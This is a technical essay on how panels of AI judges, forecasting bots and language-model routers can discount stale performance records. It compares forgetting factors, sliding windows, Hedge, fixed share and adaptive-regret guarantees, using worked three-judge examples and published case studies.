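The new Mistral's collapse also depended on the prompt and the task. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the model's scores spread out again, though still much less than the old version's. When they asked for a list of defects instead of a score, the new version's defect counts distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones better than the old version's did. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on the combination of model, prompt and task, and a change in any of them can make its record stale.

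An upgrade makes credit stale all at once. The old record is as good as ever until the day of the upgrade, when it starts describing a model that is no longer on the panel. A single half-life would discount the record too quickly for a judge whose version stays fixed and too slowly for one that has just changed. Also, five replacements chosen by researchers can't show how often upgrades do harm in practice.

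### When the standard changes

Companies that use AI judges sometimes revise what counts as a good answer. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Netflix, where a language model writes short explanations of why a member might like a title and LLM judges check them against three essential criteria. In a five-week test, the system evaluated hundreds of thousands of explanations a week.

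Each week, at least three people relabelled each of about 300 explanations, and the majority label served as the correct answer. Netflix compared the judge's accuracy with that of the individual raters and set an alarm to go off if the judge fell more than two standard deviations below their average. The weekly sample favoured new titles, where trouble was most likely to start. The judge stayed above the limit throughout, on both new and old titles.

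This is some evidence that a judge's record can stay current for at least five weeks in a changing catalogue. But the test would miss a slow decline. For example, if the raters agreed with the majority 92% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, a judge could fall from 92% to 86% without being flagged. Its log-odds weight should then fall from 2.44 to 1.82, so about a quarter of its credit would be stale.

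The weekly reviews also found problems that the accuracy figures didn't show. Some explanations passed every criterion but were confusing. Comparisons between stand-up comedy specials were also a problem, because two specials can have similar labels but come from very different cultures. When a problem kept coming back, Netflix's writing experts revised the guidelines and retuned the judges to match.

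Human raters follow the same guidelines as the AI judges, so a revision changes the standard for both. Kong and colleagues don't report how often the experts revised the guidelines or how many old labels the revisions would reverse, so it's unclear from their account how much credit a revision makes stale. Netflix could find out by having people label the same old explanations under the original and revised guidelines.

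This kind of change also happens in steps, on dates the company chooses, and the three must-have criteria needn't change together. If the experts rewrite one, the judges' records on the other two remain valid, so discounting every record by age would throw away good evidence.

### Forecasting bots and their rivals

Forecasting tournaments give a partial record of performance over time, because some entrants return. Metaculus runs FutureEval, a tournament series for bots, and enters its own bots, each running a different language model with much the same prompt. One running OpenAI's o1 won in the first quarter of 2025, and one running o3 came second in the next quarter. In spring 2026, none of Metaculus' bots made the top ten, and only one, running GPT-5.1, made the top 20.

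So o3 fell from second place to outside the top 20 in less than a year, if both entries were the same bot. Metaculus calls the 2025 bot "metac-o3" and the 2026 one "metac-o3+asknews", after the news service it uses for research. The new name may just describe the old set-up more fully, or the research method may have changed. Metaculus also made small changes to the prompt over the life of the series, mainly to handle new types of question. The two results are therefore only roughly comparable.

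Tournament scores compare each bot with the others on the same questions, so a bot that forecasts as well as before scores lower as its rivals improve. The fall in o3's rank therefore wouldn't show that it had become a worse forecaster, even if the set-ups were identical.

Two other results suggest that this was the main reason. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots, which used nearly the same prompt, against one another, and the o3 bot came fourth. It finished ahead of some bots with newer models, including one running GPT-5.2, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The bots that overtook o3 in the main tournament mostly came from outside developers, who built their own systems for research and forecasting.

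The best bots also improved much relative to people. A team of top bots trailed Metaculus' professional forecasters by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by about 1 point in spring 2026. The questions differed between the tournaments, but the change is too large to be chance. The professionals are a more stable benchmark than other bots, which developers keep upgrading.

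o3's accuracy may still be declining in absolute terms, because as its training data age, it has to rely more on news searches to know what has happened. To measure this, Metaculus could run an unchanged o3 bot in every tournament and compare it with professionals on each set of questions. A plain Brier score wouldn't be enough, because some seasons have harder questions than others.

If o3 has declined, a panel should discount its old successes, which are now misleading. If rivals have improved instead, o3's record may still describe o3 correctly, and the newcomers' weights are wrong because their records are short or come from older versions. Discounting everyone's old results would help in this second case too, but only if the newcomers have enough recent results to show how good they are.

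The top ten of the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions for people and bots, changed considerably between spring and summer 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were still in it partway through the summer contest. Another AI system, Preseen-Chestnut, had dropped to 40th.

Luck could explain all of this turnover. If 25 equally skilled entrants competed for the ten places, each of the ten previous winners would have a 10 in 25 chance of repeating, so four would repeat on average. Fifty questions are also too few to tell the leaders apart. In the spring FutureEval tournament, which had almost 300 questions, the first-place bot averaged 18.9 points and the tenth-place bot 13.9, with uncertainty ranges of roughly 4 to 5 points either way. With fifty questions, those ranges would widen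 to about 9 and 11 points either way, roughly twice the gap between the two bots.

But luck wouldn't produce four repeats if everyone in a large field were equally good. With 200 equal entrants, the expected number is only 0.5. The result is consistent with a few dozen strong forecasters staying strong and trading the top places. We can't tell from it whether any of them declined, particularly since the summer standings were provisional and a bot can keep its name when its developer changes the model.

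### Human forecasters

People's records seem to last longer. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a US government forecasting tournament. In 2018, volunteers forecast on 188 geopolitical questions over about eight months. The researchers used results from the first 80 questions, along with intelligence tests, education, age and how actively people forecast, to predict who would be most accurate on the remaining questions.

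Their model explained only 14% of the differences between forecasters on the later questions when it used the tests and personal details alone. It explained 34% with a simple measure of past accuracy, which compared each person with others on the same questions. It explained 57% with a more refined measure, which also allowed for how early people answered and how well each question separated strong forecasters from weak ones. In the second season, the researchers recruited paid online workers, a very different group. After 200 questions, the simple measure explained 41% and the refined one 53%.

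Both calculations used the same forecasters and results, so skill can't have decayed more in one than in the other. The simple measure makes skill look less persistent than it is, partly because it ignores timing. Forecasts get easier as a question nears its end, so someone who answers late can look better than an equally skilled person who answers early. Anyone who uses such a simple measure to weight a panel can therefore mistake noise in the scores for a loss of skill.

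These seasons lasted only months, so they are weak evidence of how long skill persists over years. The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence, because about 70% of its superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If all the others had lost skill, and the same share lost the status each year, half would still have it after about two years. Some must have lost it only because they had been lucky the year before, which would make the half-life of skill longer, though it might be shorter for people who work outside elite groups.

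Two years is still more than twice as long as o3 took to fall from second place to outside the top 20. Both figures measure standing relative to others, so much of the difference may arise because superforecasters mostly compete with people who improve slowly, while bots compete with systems whose developers can swap in a better model at any time.

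## Exponential forgetting and fixed windows: the trade between lag and noise

A panel can limit stale credit without knowing when or why a member changed by counting recent cases more than old ones. It can shrink the weight of all old evidence a little with every new case, which is exponential forgetting, or keep a fixed window of recent cases and ignore the rest. Either way, the panel reacts faster to change but has less evidence about each member, so luck affects the weights more.

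### How a forgetting factor works

A forgetting factor is a number g between 0 and 1. To track a judge's accuracy, the panel keeps running totals of the judge's cases and correct verdicts. Whenever it scores a new verdict, it multiplies both totals by g, then adds 1 to the case total and, if the verdict was right, 1 to the correct total. The judge's recorded accuracy is the correct total divided by the case total. A verdict that is i cases old therefore counts gⁱ times as much as the newest one. With g = 0.98, a verdict from 10 cases ago has 82% of its original weight, and one from 100 cases ago has 13%.

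Three quantities describe how much a given factor remembers:

- The half-life is ln 2/(−ln g), the number of cases after which a verdict counts half as much. For g = 0.98 it is 34 cases.
- The memory length is 1/(1 − g), the total weight of all the cases in a long record. For g = 0.98 it is 50.
- The effective sample size is (1 + g)/(1 − g), the number of equally weighted cases that would give an average with the same random error. For g = 0.98 it is 99.

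The effective sample size is about twice the memory length because the total weight of 50 is spread over far more than 50 cases, and luck cancels out better over more cases.

In the three-judge example, A's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% while B and C stay at 75%. With forgetting, A's recorded accuracy n cases after the fall is on average 60% plus 35 points times gⁿ. This average reaches 90% when gⁿ = 0.30/0.35, and A can then no longer outvote the other two. For g = 0.98, that takes about 8 cases.

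| Forgetting factor | Effective sample size | A stops outvoting B and C after | A falls below B after | Standard error of B's recorded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 39 | 3 cases | 17 cases | 6.9 points |
| 0.98 | 99 | 8 cases | 42 cases | 4.4 points |
| 0.995 | 399 | 31 cases | 169 cases | 2.2 points |
| None (1,000 old cases) | 1,000 | 167 cases | 1,333 cases | 1.4 points |

Forgetting keeps the delay from growing with the length of the record. At g = 0.98, the delay is about 8 cases whether A has 1,000 old cases or 10,000, because cases before the last few hundred have almost no weight.

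The last column shows the noise that forgetting adds. B's true accuracy stays at 75%, but with g = 0.98 its recorded accuracy is typically off by 4.4 points, and this error never shrinks, however long B serves on the panel.

By a rough estimate, the panel using the full record loses about 31 verdicts after A's fall, compared with a majority vote, while the panel using g = 0.98 loses only one or two. But from then on a majority vote is the best policy, and the panel follows it only as long as no judge outweighs the other two combined. With g = 0.98, noise in the weights lets one judge outweigh the other two about 30% of the time, when B or C happens to look much better than the other. The panel then follows that judge and is right 75% of the time instead of 78.75%, so it loses about 11 verdicts per 1,000 cases overall. The panel using the full record loses almost none this way. If nothing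 else changes, the panel that forgets loses its whole advantage after about 2,700 cases.

A factor of 0.995 is a better compromise here. The panel loses about 6 verdicts after the fall, but only about 1 per 1,000 cases to noise. The shorter memory would do better only if falls like A's came every few hundred cases.

### The best memory length for steady drift

If a judge is right with probability p, and p changes gradually by d per case, some memory length m minimises the error in the judge's recorded accuracy.

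The error has two parts. The variance due to luck is p(1 − p) divided by the effective sample size, which is roughly 2m. The lag is the amount by which the judge has changed since the evidence came in. Seen from the next case, the evidence is on average m cases old, so the lag is dm. The expected squared error is therefore about

p(1 − p)/(2m) + d²m².

A longer memory shrinks the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

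m³ = p(1 − p)/(4d²).

For a judge that is right 80% of the time and whose accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points per case, m³ is 0.16/0.000004 = 40,000, so m is about 34 cases and g is about 0.97. Luck then causes a typical error of 4.8 points, and lag causes an error of 3.4 points. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 5.9 points.

That is often more than the real difference between two members. If another judge is 4 points better and declines at the same rate, the lag cancels out when the two are compared, but the luck doesn't. With independent errors, the better judge would have the worse record more than a quarter of the time. This is the best that a simple forgetting factor can do at that rate of drift.

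A loss of 0.1 points per case is fast, since it adds up to 10 points over 100 cases. If the drift is ten times slower, the best memory length is about 159 cases and the typical error is 2.7 points. The error falls by only about half because it depends on the cube root of the drift.

In *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, Lee and Wong (2026) derive a similar rule for a system that chooses among language models using a window of recent results. They bound the error by a noise term that shrinks as the window grows, plus the total drift inside the window. Their best window length also grows as the ratio of noise to drift per request, raised to the two-thirds power, so the relationship isn't limited to accuracy or exponential forgetting.

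The people running a panel rarely know how fast its members drift, but the memory length doesn't have to be exact. In the example with m = 34, halving the memory raises the typical error from 5.9 to 7.1 points, and doubling it raises the error to 7.6.

Kruijssen, Valieva and Longmore (2025), in *Optimizing Decentralized Online Learning for Supervised Regression and Classification Problems*, found a similarly broad range of good settings. They simulated a network that combines predictions from many models over 1,000 rounds, and varied how quickly it forgot each model's past performance. Memory lengths from about 10 to 3,000 rounds worked about equally well, while using only the latest round or barely updating was worse. They chose 10 rounds so the network could adapt quickly. But their simulated models mostly improved together early on and had no lasting reversals, so the experiment is weak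 evidence about how short a memory a panel needs when its members' accuracy rankings change.

Another option is to run several forgetting factors at once, as *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) does for forecasts. Each factor produces its own forecast, and a second layer weights the forecasts by each factor's past accuracy. The second layer still has to learn from past results, but it doesn't require an estimate of the drift.

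### Windows

A window of W cases counts each of the last W verdicts fully and ignores older ones. It is easy to explain, and its effective sample size is W. But the panel has to store every verdict in the window so that it can remove each one as it expires, whereas a forgetting factor needs only the two running totals.

A fixed window and a forgetting factor perform equally well under steady drift if the window's length equals the factor's effective sample size, because they then have the same random error and their evidence has the same average age. For a factor of 0.98, that window is 99 cases long. A window of 50 cases, equal to the factor's memory length, has about half the lag, but its standard error for judge B is 6.1 points instead of 4.4.

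They differ after a sudden change. The table gives A's average recorded accuracy after its fall to 60%.

| Cases since the fall | Forgetting factor 0.98 | Window of 99 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 8 | 90% | 92% |
| 25 | 81% | 86% |
| 50 | 73% | 77% |
| 79 | 67% | 67% |
| 99 | 65% | 60% |
| 150 | 62% | 60% |

Exponential forgetting reacts faster at first because it gives the most weight to the newest verdicts, while the window counts a verdict from 90 cases ago as much as the latest one. A keeps control for 14 cases with the window and 8 with forgetting. Later the window becomes the more up to date of the two, since after 99 cases it contains no verdicts from before A's accuracy fell.

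Forgetting is usually better for a vote, because the early cases matter most. It is also somewhat better for a panel that averages probabilities, where the loss depends on the squared error in the weights. Summed over the whole adjustment, the squared lag in A's record is about a quarter smaller with forgetting than with the window.

### Forgetting versus flattening

A panel can make Hedge discount old losses by multiplying each member's cumulative loss by g before adding the latest loss. Chernov and Zhdanov (2010) prove bounds on the discounted loss of such rules in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss*.

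With a learning rate of 0.5, A keeps control for about 1,324 cases after its fall without forgetting, and a forgetting factor of 0.98 cuts this to about 34.

But the discount also makes the weights more equal, even if no member has changed. If each loss is between 0 and 1, a discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − g). One member's weight can therefore never be more than

exp(h/(1 − g))

times another's, where h is the learning rate. Without forgetting there is no limit.

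Suppose A is still right 95% of the time, B and C are right 75% of the time, and h is 0.1. With g = 0.98, A's discounted total is on average 10 errors lower than B's or C's, so A has e¹ = 2.7 times the weight of either and outvotes them both. With g = 0.95, the gap is only 4 errors and A has only 1.5 times the weight of either, so B and C usually win when they agree. The panel's accuracy drops from about 95% toward the 91.9% of a majority vote. This happens because the shorter memory makes the weights more equal, even though all three are as accurate as before.

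This can mislead anyone who tests forgetting. If lowering g improves a panel, the old evidence may have been stale, or the weights may have been too unequal to begin with. In the second case, keeping the whole record and using a smaller h would have improved the panel just as much.

To separate the two effects, the panel can divide each member's discounted loss by the discounted number of cases, and set

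w proportional to exp(−k × discounted average loss).

Now g controls only the length of the memory, and k controls only how sharply the weights respond to differences in accuracy. This is the same as setting h to k(1 − g). With k = 5, h is 0.1 for g = 0.98 and 0.25 for g = 0.95, and A has about 2.7 times B's weight in both cases. A fair test of forgetting holds k fixed and compares a panel that forgets with one that uses its full record.

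Kruijssen and colleagues use one setting for memory length and another for how steeply weight rises with performance. Similar memory lengths worked for predicting numbers and for classifying cases, but classification needed a steeper relationship between performance and weight. They couldn't have found this if a single setting had controlled both memory length and steepness.

Log-odds weights and inverse Brier weights are based on averages, so forgetting doesn't automatically flatten them. Forgetting flattens them slightly if the panel adds imaginary cases to each record, as Li's Beta-based aggregator does. With a memory length of 50, even a judge that is never wrong gets a log-odds weight of at most ln(51/1) = 3.93, the same as a judge known to be right 98% of the time.

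### Dynamic model averaging

Raftery, Kárný and Ettler developed dynamic model averaging, which uses a forgetting factor, for a steel-rolling mill (*Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, 2010). The mill squeezes metal strip to a target thickness, and the operators need to predict the thickness before they can measure it. Several models can make the prediction, and the best one may change.

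The method weights each model by the probability that it is currently the best one. After each new measurement, the forgetting step raises every probability to a power α slightly below 1, adds a tiny constant, and rescales the results to sum to one. The updating step then multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the measured thickness under that model, and rescales again.

Apart from the tiny constant, this is Hedge with discounted log loss and a learning rate of 1, so forgetting old losses evens out the weights. If two models have probabilities of 90% and 10% and fit the next 100 measurements equally well, then with α = 0.99 the probabilities drift to about 69% and 31%.

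Without forgetting, the researchers would have needed a probability for every possible switch between models, which for 17 models means a table of 289 numbers. Forgetting replaces that table with a single number, α. When they used three models, one of which was clearly best, the method quickly settled on that one. With 17 models, it predicted better than the best physical model at the start of the process, when control is hardest, and about equally well afterwards.

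Raftery and colleagues also apply a forgetting factor to the coefficients inside each model. This resembles letting a judge learn from recent cases while the panel separately discounts the judge's old verdicts. The trade-off is the same at both levels. *Dynamic Model Averaging for Practitioners in Economics and Finance* (2016) notes that forgetting makes a model more flexible but increases the variance of its predictions. Users typically set α close to 1. For example, *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window* (2014) uses 0.99, which gives a memory length of 100 periods.

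The tiny constant matters a great deal. Raftery and colleagues added it to keep a few odd measurements from pushing a model's probability so low that a computer treats it as zero. A probability of exactly zero stays there, because raising it to a power or multiplying it by a likelihood still gives zero. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (2019) simulated a case in which the best of three models changes more than once. Without the constant, the method failed to find the best model after the second change, even with α at 0.9, far below the usual values. So an analyst who sees the method adapt quickly may attribute this to the forgetting factor when it is due to the constant. Fixed share, a similar device in online learning, regularly gives every member a small part of the total weight.

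Stronger forgetting has had mixed results on real data. *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) tested several forgetting factors in dynamic model averaging. Very low factors, which forget fastest, did well on two datasets where conditions changed a lot, roughly matching an untuned rival method. On three other datasets, the paper's own weighting methods still did better.

### The Beta reputation system

Sellers in online markets can also change their behavior after earning good ratings. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) keeps a total of positive feedback, r, and a total of negative feedback, s, for each seller, and multiplies both by a forgetting factor before adding new feedback. A factor of 1 forgets nothing, and a factor of 0 counts only the latest feedback. The expected chance that the next transaction goes well is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). This is the discounted accuracy record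 described earlier, with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added.

*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) shows how sensitive exponential forgetting makes a rating to a single failure. After five successes and no failures, the estimated chance of another success is 86% without forgetting, and it drops to 75% if the next transaction fails. With a decay factor of 0.5, the estimate drops from about 75% to just under 50%.

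They also prove that forgetting limits how certain a rating can become. By their formula, a forgetting factor of 0.9 caps the evidence at ten observations, no matter how long the seller has been trading. A panel that forgets this quickly can't reliably tell a judge that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80%.

To find out when forgetting helps, ElSalamouny and colleagues modelled a member that switches at random among four hidden states, in which it succeeds 100%, 70%, 30% or 0% of the time. If the member never switches, all its past results stay relevant, so it's best to forget nothing. Forgetting nothing is also best if the member is more likely to switch than to stay at each step, because its last few results then barely help predict the next one, and the long-run average predicts it best. Forgetting helps only when the member switches occasionally but stays in each state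 long enough for the panel to learn its new accuracy.

That range covers a judge whose developer replaces the model every few months, provided the panel checks many cases between replacements. A judge whose accuracy varies from case to case because the subject keeps changing falls outside it. The panel then needs a separate record for each subject, and forgetting would only add noise.

### Language-model routers

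A router sends each request to one of several language models, usually to get good answers at a low cost. Routing doesn't combine outputs, but it also requires deciding how far to trust each model's record. Several 2026 routers have been tested with forgetting or windows.

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) uses a forgetting factor of 0.997, which gives a memory length of 333 requests and a half-life of about 231. Its router chooses among a cheap Llama model, a mid-priced Mistral model and an expensive Gemini model, and an AI judge scores the answers. One test on 1,824 prompts lowered Mistral's scores by about 18% for the middle third, without changing its price or giving any other warning. At a moderate budget, the router cut Mistral's share of requests from 71% to 50%. When Mistral's quality returned to normal, its share rose only to 54%, and average quality reached 97.5% of its original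 level.

The long memory partly explains the slow recovery. After the 608 requests of the final third, the last results from the bad period still had about 16% of their original weight. So in the final third, Mistral's bad record was the stale one.

A panel can score every member on every case, but a router gets an answer only from the model it chose, so forgetting doesn't correct the record of a model that the router has stopped using. If a model was right on 60 of 100 requests, multiplying both numbers by 0.5 leaves 30 of 50. The estimated accuracy is still 60%, but it is less certain, and the router has to try the model again to detect any improvement.

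Taberner-Miller's router therefore gives each model a bonus for uncertainty, which grows while the model is idle. After a model goes unused for 608 requests, its bonus is about 2.5 times as large as it would otherwise be. Taberner-Miller capped the growth at about 14 times, because without a cap the router would eventually pick any unused model, however expensive.

These repeated tests can cost a lot. In a separate experiment with changing prices, a version without forgetting overspent the tightest budget by 7% in the first phase, before any price had changed. A version with forgetting but no active budget control overspent it by 162%, because its estimates for expensive models stayed uncertain enough that it kept trying them. Adding the budget control cut the overspending to 1%.

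The forgetting factor also depends on how developers tune it. When Taberner-Miller tuned for performance on stable data alone, the best factor was 1, meaning no forgetting. Adding a simulated model failure to the tuning changed the choice to 0.997, which lowered the score on stable data by only about 0.08%. Tuning a panel on randomly shuffled cases will also favor no forgetting, since shuffling removes the changes that would make forgetting useful.

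To deal with unseen answers, Lee and Wong's router audits a random share of requests by running every model and scoring all the answers, which keeps the records of unused models current. They simulated 4,800 requests, with changes in the models and the mix of tasks after requests 1,600 and 3,200, and audited about 28% of them. The table compares three routers with one that always uses each model's actual current quality.

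| Evidence the router uses | Share of the best achievable value |
|---|---|
| Last 700 requests | 97.6% |
| All requests so far | 97.6% |
| First 400 requests only | 96.9% |

The router with the window recovered faster after the second change, but over the whole run it tied with the router that used all the evidence. Both beat the frozen router, so the benefit came from continuing to learn, and discarding old evidence added no measurable benefit. The window might have done better with more changes or a longer history before each one, since a router that uses its full record adapts more slowly as the record grows. In a further test, very short windows were too noisy and very long ones mixed incompatible periods.

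*BALLAD* (Verma, Anand and Ranu, 2026) uses a router to choose which language model writes the next candidate program in a search for better algorithms. The router rewards models whose programs later led to improvements, but counts only the credit from recent rounds. The paper also compares two simpler routers that differ mainly in whether they use a sliding window or the full record. On three optimisation problems, the sliding-window router averaged 6.31 and the full-record router 6.24, where lower is better. Each ran only three times per problem, and the full-record router's scores varied by about 0.36 between runs, so the difference could easily be chance.

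## Switching between members: what online learning guarantees

Forgetting factors and windows make a panel react faster, but a good result on one set of cases doesn't guarantee a good result on the next. Online learning provides proven limits on how much worse a panel can do than a given comparator, for any sequence of cases. Whether such a limit protects against stale credit depends on the comparator.

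### What Hedge's guarantee allows

György, Linder and Lugosi (2012), in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts*, give the standard guarantee for Hedge. Suppose the loss on each case is between 0 and 1, and the learning rate falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases so far. After T cases, the total loss of a panel with N members is then at most

√(T ln N)

above that of its best single member. For three judges and 2,000 cases, that is 47 errors.

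The guarantee covers panels that average probabilities and use a loss like the Brier score. It also covers panels that pick one judge at random for each case, with probabilities equal to the weights, and adopt its verdict. A weighted vote can make up to twice as many errors as the random pick makes on average, because the vote may be wrong whenever judges with at least half the weight are wrong. The error counts below are for the random pick unless the text mentions a vote.

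After a shift, the best single member is the wrong comparator. In the three-judge example, A makes 50 errors in its first 1,000 cases and then 0.40 per case, while B makes 0.25 per case throughout. By case 2,333, each has made about 583 errors. A panel that had followed A until then would have no regret against the best single judge, although it would have made 200 more errors than a panel that switched to B when A's error rate rose. The guarantee would still hold if the panel followed A for about 360 more cases.

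Hedge really does behave like this, which is why A kept control for about 1,324 cases in the earlier calculation.

### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, chose a harder comparator. They divide the cases into segments and compare the panel with a rule that follows the best member of each segment. Their main algorithm, fixed share, adds one step to Hedge. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write it as follows:

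1. Multiply each member's weight by exp(−h × loss), where h is the learning rate, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
2. Take a small share s of the total weight and divide it equally among all N members, so that each new weight is (1 − s) × the old weight + s/N.

Suppose A has 90% of the weight and B and C have 5% each, with h = 0.5 and s = 0.01. A gets the next case wrong and the others get it right. The loss step multiplies A's weight by 0.61, and after rescaling, A has 84.5% and the others 7.7% each. The sharing step then takes 1% of everyone's weight and gives each judge a third of a percentage point, which leaves A with 84.0% and B and C with 8.0% each.

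The sharing step has little effect on any one case, but it keeps every weight above s/N. Under Hedge, a judge with 200 more errors than A has a weight e¹⁰⁰ times smaller than A's, and must then make 200 fewer errors than A to catch up. Under fixed share, the gap in weights never grows that large. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that raising any weight that falls below a set minimum gives nearly the same guarantee.

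If the comparator switches members k times in T cases, the extra loss of fixed share is at most

[ln N + k ln(N/s) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − s))]/h + hT/8.

The term ln N accounts for finding the first good member. Each switch then adds ln(N/s)/h, which is 11.4 errors in this example. The next term adds a small amount for every case without a switch, because the panel keeps giving weight to members whose accuracy doesn't justify it. The last term, hT/8, accounts for reacting to losses that may just be bad luck.

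With a larger share, the bound allows fewer errors for each switch but more for stable periods. For a given learning rate, the bound is lowest when s = k/(T − 1), which is roughly the fraction of cases at which the best member changes. Whoever runs the panel has to guess that fraction in advance. A wrong guess has little effect on the errors allowed for switches, because halving s adds only ln 2/h, or 1.4 errors, for each one.

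For forecasts scored by log loss, the guarantee is much tighter. *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) gives Herbster and Warmuth's bound for this case. With three forecasters, 2,000 questions and one switch, the total extra log loss is at most 10.4 if the panel chooses the best share, or about 0.005 per question. Yes-or-no verdicts don't allow such a small bound because the panel can't hedge its answer.

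### The three-judge panel with fixed share

With a share of 0.01, B's weight is never below 0.0033 and A's is never above 0.9933, so A can have at most 298 times as much weight as B. After A's fall, it makes 0.15 more errors per case than B. With h = 0.5, the logarithm of the ratio between their weights therefore falls by an average of 0.075 per case, and B overtakes A after at most about

ln 298/0.075 = 76 cases.

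This doesn't depend on the length of A's old record. Under Hedge, B needs about 1,333 cases, and ten times as many if A's record is ten times as long. With fixed share, B and C together can outvote A even sooner, after at most about 67 cases.

The delay is usually shorter than 76 cases, because B rarely starts at the minimum weight. While A is right 95% of the time and B 75%, B has about 4% of the weight on average, more than ten times the minimum.

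The proven bound on the panel's errors is much weaker. If the panel sees 1,000 cases before the fall and 1,000 after it, the best rule with one switch makes 300 errors. Following A throughout means 450 errors, and following B means 500. With h = 0.5 and s = 0.01, the bound is 479 errors, 179 more than the switching rule makes, so it doesn't prove that the panel beats A. The bound is lowest at h = 0.21 and s = 0.0005, where it is 404 errors, 104 more than the switching rule makes, and this does prove that the panel beats A.

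But those values also make the panel slower to react, since B may then need up to about 280 cases to overtake A. The proof has to cover sequences in which the judges' errors come at the worst possible moments, and a low learning rate protects against those. If the main danger is a sudden fall like A's, other settings work better even though their guarantee is weaker.

### Discounted, adaptive and later guarantees

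A panel that uses a forgetting factor can have a guarantee of its own. Chernov and Zhdanov compare the panel with the member that has the lowest discounted loss. For losses between 0 and 1 and a forgetting factor g, they give a rule whose discounted loss is never more than

√(ln N/(1 − g))

above that member's. With three judges and g = 0.98, this is 7.4 errors. The largest possible discounted total is 50, so the panel's recent error rate is within 15 percentage points of the best judge's. With g = 0.995, the margin shrinks to 7.4 points, but the word "recent" then covers four times as many cases. For log loss, the margin is only ln 3 = 1.1 in the discounted total, at any value of g.

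This guarantee holds after every case. Its comparator switches from A to B once A's discounted record is worse than B's, which takes about 42 cases on average with g = 0.98. No one has to estimate the number of switches, but someone has to choose g. The guarantee also holds if g changes from case to case, so a panel could discount past cases very little in ordinary times and heavily on the day a company replaces a judge.

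Adaptive regret is the panel's loss over a stretch of consecutive cases, minus the loss of the member that did best in that stretch. A panel with low adaptive regret on every stretch can't follow a failed member for long, because its regret would be high on the stretch that starts with the failure. Adamskiy and colleagues calculate the exact worst case for fixed share under log loss. It occurs when the best member for the stretch starts with the lowest possible weight because it predicted very badly just before. With three members and s = 0.01, the panel's extra log loss is at most 6.4 over any 100 cases and 12.4 over any 1,000.

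They also prove that for any algorithm, some version of fixed share has a worst case at least as good. Adding up fixed share's adaptive regret over successive segments gives Herbster and Warmuth's bound, which shows that fixed share can follow a switching comparator because it does well on every segment.

A panel can avoid choosing the share by giving out 1/t after t cases. Its extra log loss on any stretch that ends at case T is then at most ln(NT), or 8.7 for three members and 2,000 cases. The shrinking share makes an older panel only a little slower to switch. With a learning rate of 0.5, B would overtake A after at most about 107 cases if A's fall came at case 1,000, and about 137 if it came at case 10,000.

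In *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, Bousquet proposes a way to learn the share from the data. Learning it this way adds the same loss as estimating a coin's bias from its tosses, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. The method needs memory proportional to the number of members times the number of cases, whereas fixed share needs one number per member.

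For losses between 0 and 1, the guarantee can be weaker when the number of switches, k, isn't known beforehand. György and colleagues report guarantees of order √((k + 1)T ln T) if k is known and (k + 1)√(T ln T) if it isn't. With nine switches, the second bound is about three times as large.

*Optimal Tracking in Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gokcesu and Kozat, 2022) removes most of these requirements. Gokcesu and Kozat compare their algorithm with any sequence of weightings, such as one that moves gradually from 80% on A to equal weights, and measure the sequence's difficulty by the total change in its weights. The algorithm doesn't need to know the number of cases, the range of the losses or the amount of change. They also prove that no algorithm could do much better in the worst case. For three judges, 2,000 cases and one complete switch, their lower limit is about 22 errors, so no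 rule could bring the 104 errors allowed by fixed share close to zero.

| Guarantee | Comparator | What the panel must choose in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Best single member over all cases | Nothing, if the learning rate falls over time |
| Fixed share | Best sequence of members with k switches | Learning rate and share, ideally from k and T |
| Discounted loss | Member with the lowest discounted loss | Forgetting factor |
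| Adaptive regret | Best single member in any stretch | Share, or nothing for log loss with a share of 1/t |
| Gokcesu and Kozat | Any changing set of weights | Nothing |

### Members that join late or abstain

So far, we have assumed that every member judges every case. In practice, a new judge may join at case 1,001, or a judge may decline legal questions. Plain Hedge handles newcomers badly. If a new judge starts with a cumulative loss of zero while A has 50 errors, and the learning rate is 0.5, the new judge gets e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times A's weight before it has judged anything.

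In online learning, a member that sometimes abstains is called a specialist, or sleeping expert. Adamskiy and colleagues describe the standard solution, which is to treat an absent member as if it had the same loss as the panel. The panel divides the weight among the members that are present and updates only their weights. If the panel reserved a quarter of the weight for judge D at the start, D has 25% when it arrives, and the others share the remaining 75% according to their records.

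Under log loss, the panel's total loss on the cases a specialist judged exceeds the specialist's own by at most ln N. A judge that answers only legal questions therefore limits the panel's loss on those questions and has no effect on the rest.

This protects absent members from losing credit unfairly, but it can also preserve stale credit. If a company replaces a judge's model while the judge is inactive, the new model starts with the old model's weight.

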